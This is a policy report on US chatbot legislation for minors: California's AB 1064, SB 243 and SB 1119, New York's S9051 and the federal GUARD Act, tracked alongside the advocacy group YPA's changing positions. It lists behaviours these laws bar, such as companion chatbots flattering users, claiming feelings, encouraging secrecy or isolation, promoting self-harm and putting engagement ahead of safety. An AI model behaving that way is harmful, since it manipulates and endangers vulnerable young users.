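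CCIA's argument against AB 1064 relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. A year later, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the opposing argument in *Companion chatbots* (2026). They argued that people choose a video game's content but nobody chooses a chatbot's particular reply, so restricting the reply may not restrict any person's expression. They also cited the Florida judge who rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in the Setzer case.

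This addresses the company's right to speak better than it addresses the teenager's right to receive information, which was CCIA's main concern. The staff acknowledged that it is unclear whether courts will extend that right to machine-generated text. Until an appeal court decides, a ban on offering companions to 17-year-olds carries a real legal risk, much greater than that of requiring crisis-line referrals.

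### The veto

Newsom wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that adolescents have to learn to use AI safely, and that the state can't prepare them for a future where AI is everywhere by keeping them away from it. He also promised to work with the legislature on a bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

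Newsom's prediction was plausible for companion chatbots, because many companies facing large penalties and an unclear standard would have shut minors out. It was less plausible for AI in general, since a company could have kept its teenage users by dropping the unprompted emotional questions, and the bill excluded tools made solely for research or efficiency. Newsom doesn't address either point in his message.

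Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, noted that the veto message echoed the industry's criticisms. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, had each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, though that covered many bills. Common Sense Media, AB 1064's sponsor, reported over $94,000. The bill's supporters also included the state's attorney general and, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025), nearly 70 organisations. The legislature had passed the bill by 31 to 6 in the Senate and 60 to 8 in the Assembly.

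### Where YPA stood

Sparkle Rainey, YPA's communications director, gave the group's view of the two bills in *California fails to protect families from AI exploitation* (Washington Examiner, 2025). Rainey called AB 1064 "a crucial piece of legislation" and accused Newsom of putting technology companies ahead of families. She wrote that the law he signed, which she misnumbered "AB 243", lacked AB 1064's "substantive protections and accountability measures". Hiner does not appear to have commented publicly on either bill.

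Rainey was right about the protections. The two bills are closer on accountability. SB 243 guarantees at least $1,000 per violation to anyone who proves an injury, while AB 1064 set no minimum but allowed punitive damages and penalties sought by the attorney general. In her op-ed, Rainey also worries about young men who turn to chatbots for romance and young adults who "substitute programs for spouses". AB 1064 would not have protected them, because it covered only people under 18.

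There is no sign that YPA worked on either bill before the veto. The support lists for SB 243 from April, July and September 2025 do not include it; the youth group listed in April and September is the National AI Youth Council. YPA is also missing from the AB 1064 support lists in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) and the Senate's floor analysis of late August. Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, YPA's partners in the Replika complaint, supported AB 1064, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025). YPA could be among the unnamed members of the later coalition of nearly 70. Its only known connection with SB 243 is Rainey's criticism.

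### The bills of 2026

The promised follow-up began outside the legislature in early 2026, when Common Sense Media and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Child-safety and civil society groups objected to the measure and the process, and the partners stopped pursuing it. Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023 by Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, incorporated much of the measure's framework.

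As it stood at the beginning of July, SB 1119 would have limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours of total use a day. The company would have had to delete the 15-year-old's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. If her account was linked to a parent's, the parent would have learned of a substantial risk of harm within 12 hours. The company would also have had to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be sentient, discouraging breaks or flattering her excessively. The bill restored the annual outside audits that had been cut from SB 243.

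Padilla's other bill, the much shorter SB 300, would delete "institute reasonable measures" from SB 243's rule on sexual content and extend the rule beyond images, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), a separate analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The rule would then cover written role-play, but a company would also be liable for a single failure, however hard it had tried to prevent one. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce called this close to strict liability and said it was too early to rewrite an untested law. The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 to 0 and SB 1119 by 39 to 0.

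In September 2026 Newsom signed a package of child-safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). SB 1119 included session limits, so its framework presumably became law at least in part, through either that bill or AB 2023. SB 300 had no session limits, so their enactment doesn't show what happened to it.

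YPA is not on the July 2026 support list for either of Padilla's bills, although Encode and Common Sense Media backed SB 1119. Other advocates thought even SB 1119 was too mild. A California teachers' union wanted the bill to ban companies from programming companions to simulate affection or friendship with children. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and a group called Parent Collective would support it only if Padilla borrowed from a bill New York had just passed, which built on the language of AB 1064.

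## New York and the model bills: keeping human-like chatbots from minors

In November 2025, a month after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, YPA and a coalition of other groups proposed keeping human-like chatbots away from minors altogether. The coalition drew on both left and right, including the consumer groups Public Citizen and Consumer Federation of America, the conservative think tank American Compass, the Christian lobby Family Policy Alliance, and author Jonathan Haidt's group, The Anxious Generation.

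Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* reported that the coalition wanted only adults to have access to chatbots that "build relationships with users or otherwise behave in a human-like manner". It wanted any bill to require "reasonable" age verification by companies, include a private right of action, and allow enforcement by the FTC and state attorneys general. The groups were open to exempting therapeutic chatbots that meet medical device rules or that patients use under a doctor's supervision, which fits YPA's earlier request to the Food and Drug Administration.

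The coalition's definition of "human-like features" includes anything that might convince someone that a chatbot has "humanity, sentience, emotions or desires". This is a low bar, since people in the 1960s attributed understanding to ELIZA, a program that mostly rephrased their sentences as questions. It is also unclear from the definition whether a phrase like "I'd love to help" counts if it might mislead a six-year-old but not a 17-year-old.

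Hiner told Axios that companions are a "crutch" for kids that can fill a "loneliness gap" for a while but weaken their "ability to connect with other people". He is claiming that children lose a skill, which is more specific than claiming only that companions displace time with other people. The experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks doesn't test this, because it measured how often people saw each other, not how good they were at connecting.

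### The People-First Chatbot Bill

Two months later YPA endorsed the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill that does not ban companions for minors. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) drafted it for Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. YPA is one of about 70 endorsers, and nothing indicates that it helped write the bill.

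The bill treats chatbots as products and makes a company liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the company took all reasonable care. American product liability law normally also requires a defect in the product, which the bill's liability section doesn't mention. A court might still require one. If it didn't, companies would in effect be insuring their users against any injury their chatbots cause.

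Most of the other rules concern data. Companies could not sell users' conversations, use them to target advertising, or train models on minors' conversations. They could train on an adult's conversations only with that adult's consent. They would also have to tell users that the chatbot isn't human before its first reply, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks, and assess the risks to users every month.

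The drafters expect the data rules to make manipulative companion features much harder to build. That seems optimistic, because a companion could still remember everything a user had typed. The bill limits personal data from other sources much more strictly than what users type into the chat. But the companion could not sort the user into a personality type and adapt to it, unless this was necessary to fulfil an express request.

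Users could sue for $5,000 for each violation of the data rules. For missing notices, they could sue for $5,000 in total, or for their actual damages if those were higher. The bill also declares that a violation is an injury in fact, although federal courts decide for themselves what counts as an injury. These clauses address two questions that North Carolina's Senate Bill 624 left open.

Unlike an age limit, the bill regulates the chatbot for everyone and mostly does not restrict who may use it. The partial exception is that a company would need a parent's consent to process the chats of users it knows or should know are under 13 or under 18, depending on which age the state chooses. A chatbot has to process a message to answer it, so a state that chose 18 would in effect require parental permission for users under 18 to chat at all. The November recommendations would not allow these chats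 even with a parent's permission.

### What New York's law bars

New York chose to regulate what chatbots do with minors. Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat who chairs the state Senate's technology committee, introduced S9051 in January 2026, and Assemblymember Alex Bores carried the matching bill, A10379. Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media helped to develop it. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), forbids companies to provide minors with a chatbot that does any of the following:

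- suggests that it is human, is alive or has human emotions, including as a fictional character
- implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- presents opinions as its own or makes emotional appeals
- engages in flattery or sycophancy
- raises the user's emotions unprompted
- uses health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
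- deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
- has any other companion-like or deceptive feature that the attorney general bans by regulation
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and appropriate adults
- puts engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
- produces sexually explicit material

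The law uses the term "AI companions" but covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, including ChatGPT. It exempts customer service, research and technical assistance chatbots only if they can't discuss other topics. AB 1064 was much narrower and applied only to chatbots with three companion traits.

Minors may still use chatbots without these features. A 15-year-old can ask ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis, as long as it doesn't flatter her or offer its own opinions. It would be illegal to give her access to a character like the Daenerys chatbot that Sewell Setzer talked to, even if the character never mentioned sex or suicide.

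The twelve-hour rule is the most likely to cause trouble. It targets the memory that companions use to build attachment, but it has no exception for safety. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he has thought about suicide, and on Wednesday asks about the medicines in his parents' bathroom. Read literally, the law forbids the chatbot to use the fact that makes the second question alarming. It would also stop a tutoring chatbot from remembering that a pupil is dyslexic. The attorney general can issue rules to carry out the law, and this problem would be a good one to address first.

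Other terms are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, a chatbot that replies "Good question" is arguably flattering the user. ITIF made a similar complaint about North Carolina's duty of loyalty, but companies can at least see from New York's list which behaviours to look at.

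### Hiner's statement and the lost right to sue

Hiner endorsed S9051 in the press release announcing it, the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. He said that young people don't want to see those around them "sucked into addictive chatbots" and praised Gonzalez for fighting "Big Tech's disruption of the community". The release credits James's office and Common Sense Media with developing the bill and mentions YPA only as a supporter.

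The original text of the bill he praised, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), let anyone injured by a violation sue for actual and punitive damages. If a chatbot had encouraged a user to do something self-destructive and the user then did it, the court would presume that the chatbot had contributed, and the company would have to prove otherwise. That presumption could have decided cases involving suicide, where causation is very hard to prove. The first amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), weakened the bill by removing both the private right to sue and the presumption.

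The amendments also dropped a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me". They made the bill stricter on flattery. The original barred flattery only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, while the final text bars it altogether. The last amendment removed encouragement of physical harm to others from the list, although AB 1064 had covered it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the final law. She can seek fines of up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Losing a model could cost a large company far more than the fines.

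### How companies must check age

A company may offer the barred features to a New Yorker only if it has checked the user's age and doesn't know that the user is a minor. The age check matters more, because a company that hasn't done it has to treat every user as a minor. Under California's SB 243, a company can benefit from not knowing that a user is a minor.

Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, companies must offer more than one way to verify age. They can accept a user's statement that they are a child, but not that they are an adult, and must normally delete the information immediately after the check. At least one method must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. A face scan would work without government identification, so a company could comply with the law without offering an anonymous check.

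Adults can avoid the age check by accepting the version for minors. But popular assistants compliment users and remember personal details, so most adults who want to keep their assistant as it is now will probably need to prove their age.

### Passage, signature and New York's other chatbot laws

The Assembly passed the bill unanimously on 5 June 2026, a few days after the Senate, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026) urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it "as passed". She signed it on 28 October, during her re-election campaign, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* identifies the signed bill as S9051-B, the final text described above, and there is no sign that Hochul had it amended.

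New York already had two other laws on AI companions. The first, from 2025, protects adults as well as minors. It requires a self-harm protocol and a reminder every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). S9051 leaves this law in place. The second, part of the 2026 budget, bans companions for minors on social media platforms, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. S9051 applies wherever the chatbot runs, but it bans certain features rather than companions themselves.

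### The federal GUARD Act

The closest federal counterpart to the November recommendations is the GUARD Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. It would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and create criminal penalties for companies that let minors use companions that solicit or produce sexual content. Hiner endorsed the House version in *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), published by Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, saying that companions are "designed to addict and isolate us". According to Medill News Service, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Senate version 22 to 0 on 29 April 2026, and the bill then awaited a floor debate. No floor vote has been reported since. In August another Senate panel advanced four rival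 proposals on children's online safety, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted that these would clash with a package the House had already passed.

### A change of position or an addition?

YPA began by supporting a duty toward all users in North Carolina and then called for an age limit. The dates suggest that the age limit was mostly an addition rather than a retreat from protecting adults. YPA endorsed the People-First bill, which covers users of every age, two months after the November recommendations and in the same month that Hiner praised New York's bill.

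The position on minors changed, though. In April 2025 Hiner hoped that Senate Bill 624 would be a first step towards safe companions. By November YPA had joined recommendations that minors not use human-like companions at all, even ones designed to be loyal to their users. Hiner doesn't appear to have explained the shift publicly. It may have been partly tactical, since the duty of loyalty had stalled in North Carolina and restrictions for minors tend to win votes from both parties.

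The crutch argument doesn't justify drawing the line at 18, because an adult who relies on a companion presumably loses practice with people too. To defend that line, Hiner also needs to claim that adolescents are more vulnerable. In a June 2025 advisory that Foushee's office quotes, the American Psychological Association says adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intent, and may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding. That is a good reason to protect a 14-year-old more than a 30-year-old, but hardly a reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from a 19-year-old.

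### Identity checks for everyone

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill that the GUARD Act would make every chatbot user prove their age, typically with biometrics or government identification. Having to reveal their identity may deter people from asking sensitive medical questions. EFF likewise called the bill "an age-gating mandate" that could apply to nearly every public chatbot. Alex Padilla, a US senator from California (not Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243), voted for the bill but wanted to fine-tune its age checks for the same reason.

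New York's deletion rule reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a company still has to collect the information first. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for ITIF (Ambrose, 2026), instead proposes a "child flag" that a parent would switch on once in a device's settings. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it was on, so adults wouldn't have to prove their age.

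This is clearly better for adult privacy, but it's optional, so it protects only children whose parents set it up. Some of the most isolated teenagers won't have parents who do. New York could accept the flag as proof that a user is a minor, but it couldn't assume that users without the flag are adults.

### Lost tools

The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, argued in May 2026 that S9051 would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Its *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) objected that the bill would cover educational, research and general-purpose chatbots, and that its age-check mandate was inconsistent with its "actual knowledge" standard. The objection about age checks was a fair criticism of the draft, which required companies to determine whether a user was someone they already knew to be a minor. The final text refers more sensibly to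 a user's "minor or adult status".

Legislators also added the exemption for research and technical tools after the version the Council criticised. It covers only chatbots that can't discuss anything outside their subject, so it doesn't help a teenager who uses ChatGPT for chemistry. Companies could build a plainer version for minors, and the largest probably will. Smaller ones may find it cheaper to block minors, especially when each overly friendly message could cost them $25,000.

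Ambrose advises against bans for minors, content restrictions and time limits, and thinks legislators have made a scapegoat of sycophancy. But the same report supports parental controls and rules for conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts, so the disagreement is mainly about human-like behaviour. Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, which opposed the GUARD Act, warned Medill that a generation cut off from AI tools would lack the skills to use them. That is a more convincing argument against banning all chatbots than against banning companions, because few people need a companion chatbot to learn how to use AI at work.

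### Young people who doubt bans

Hiner makes claims about what young people want, but some of them want something else. *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives* (Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa, 2026) draws on interviews and discussions with dozens of teenagers and AI developers. Fischer was a high school senior at the time. Most of the young people said that bans alone won't work, because many teenagers would get around the age checks and could end up with worse chatbots. They also found notices easy to ignore, and some saw a use for chatbots when a psychologist isn't available. Neither these interviews nor YPA's membership can show what American teenagers think in general.

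The evasion argument is weaker against New York's law than against a complete ban, because teenagers will still have a legal chatbot to use. But those who want romance, the law's main focus, will have a reason to look elsewhere. The young people proposed that companies nudge users towards human contact or offline activities during conversations. New York's law permits a chatbot to suggest calling a friend, but the chatbot may break the rule on unprompted remarks about emotions if it adds that the user seems lonely.

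### How many states have acted

Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, count sixteen chatbot laws enacted in fifteen states by late August 2026. Public Citizen's list also includes Tennessee, which makes sixteen states. New York's S9051 and California's new law came later and bring Gluck and Fryc's count to at least eighteen laws, but they add no new states.

Disclosure has been the most successful kind of provision. Fourteen of Gluck and Fryc's sixteen laws require companies to tell users that the chatbot isn't human. Public Citizen, which sorts bills by how much protection they give, listed thirteen enacted laws in June. It classed nine as protection from "extreme harms", the category that includes SB 243. It classed only Washington's law and, in part, Georgia's as protecting minors from manipulative features, the category that includes S9051.

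Bills that impose broader duties have done badly. Public Citizen lists six bills that took a data privacy approach, as much of the People-First bill does, and none had become law. Senate Bill 624 is the only one it classifies as a duty of loyalty bill. The most similar bill in another state is a Virginia bill to curb emotional dependence among users of all ages. It passed the state Senate in 2026 and carries over to 2027.
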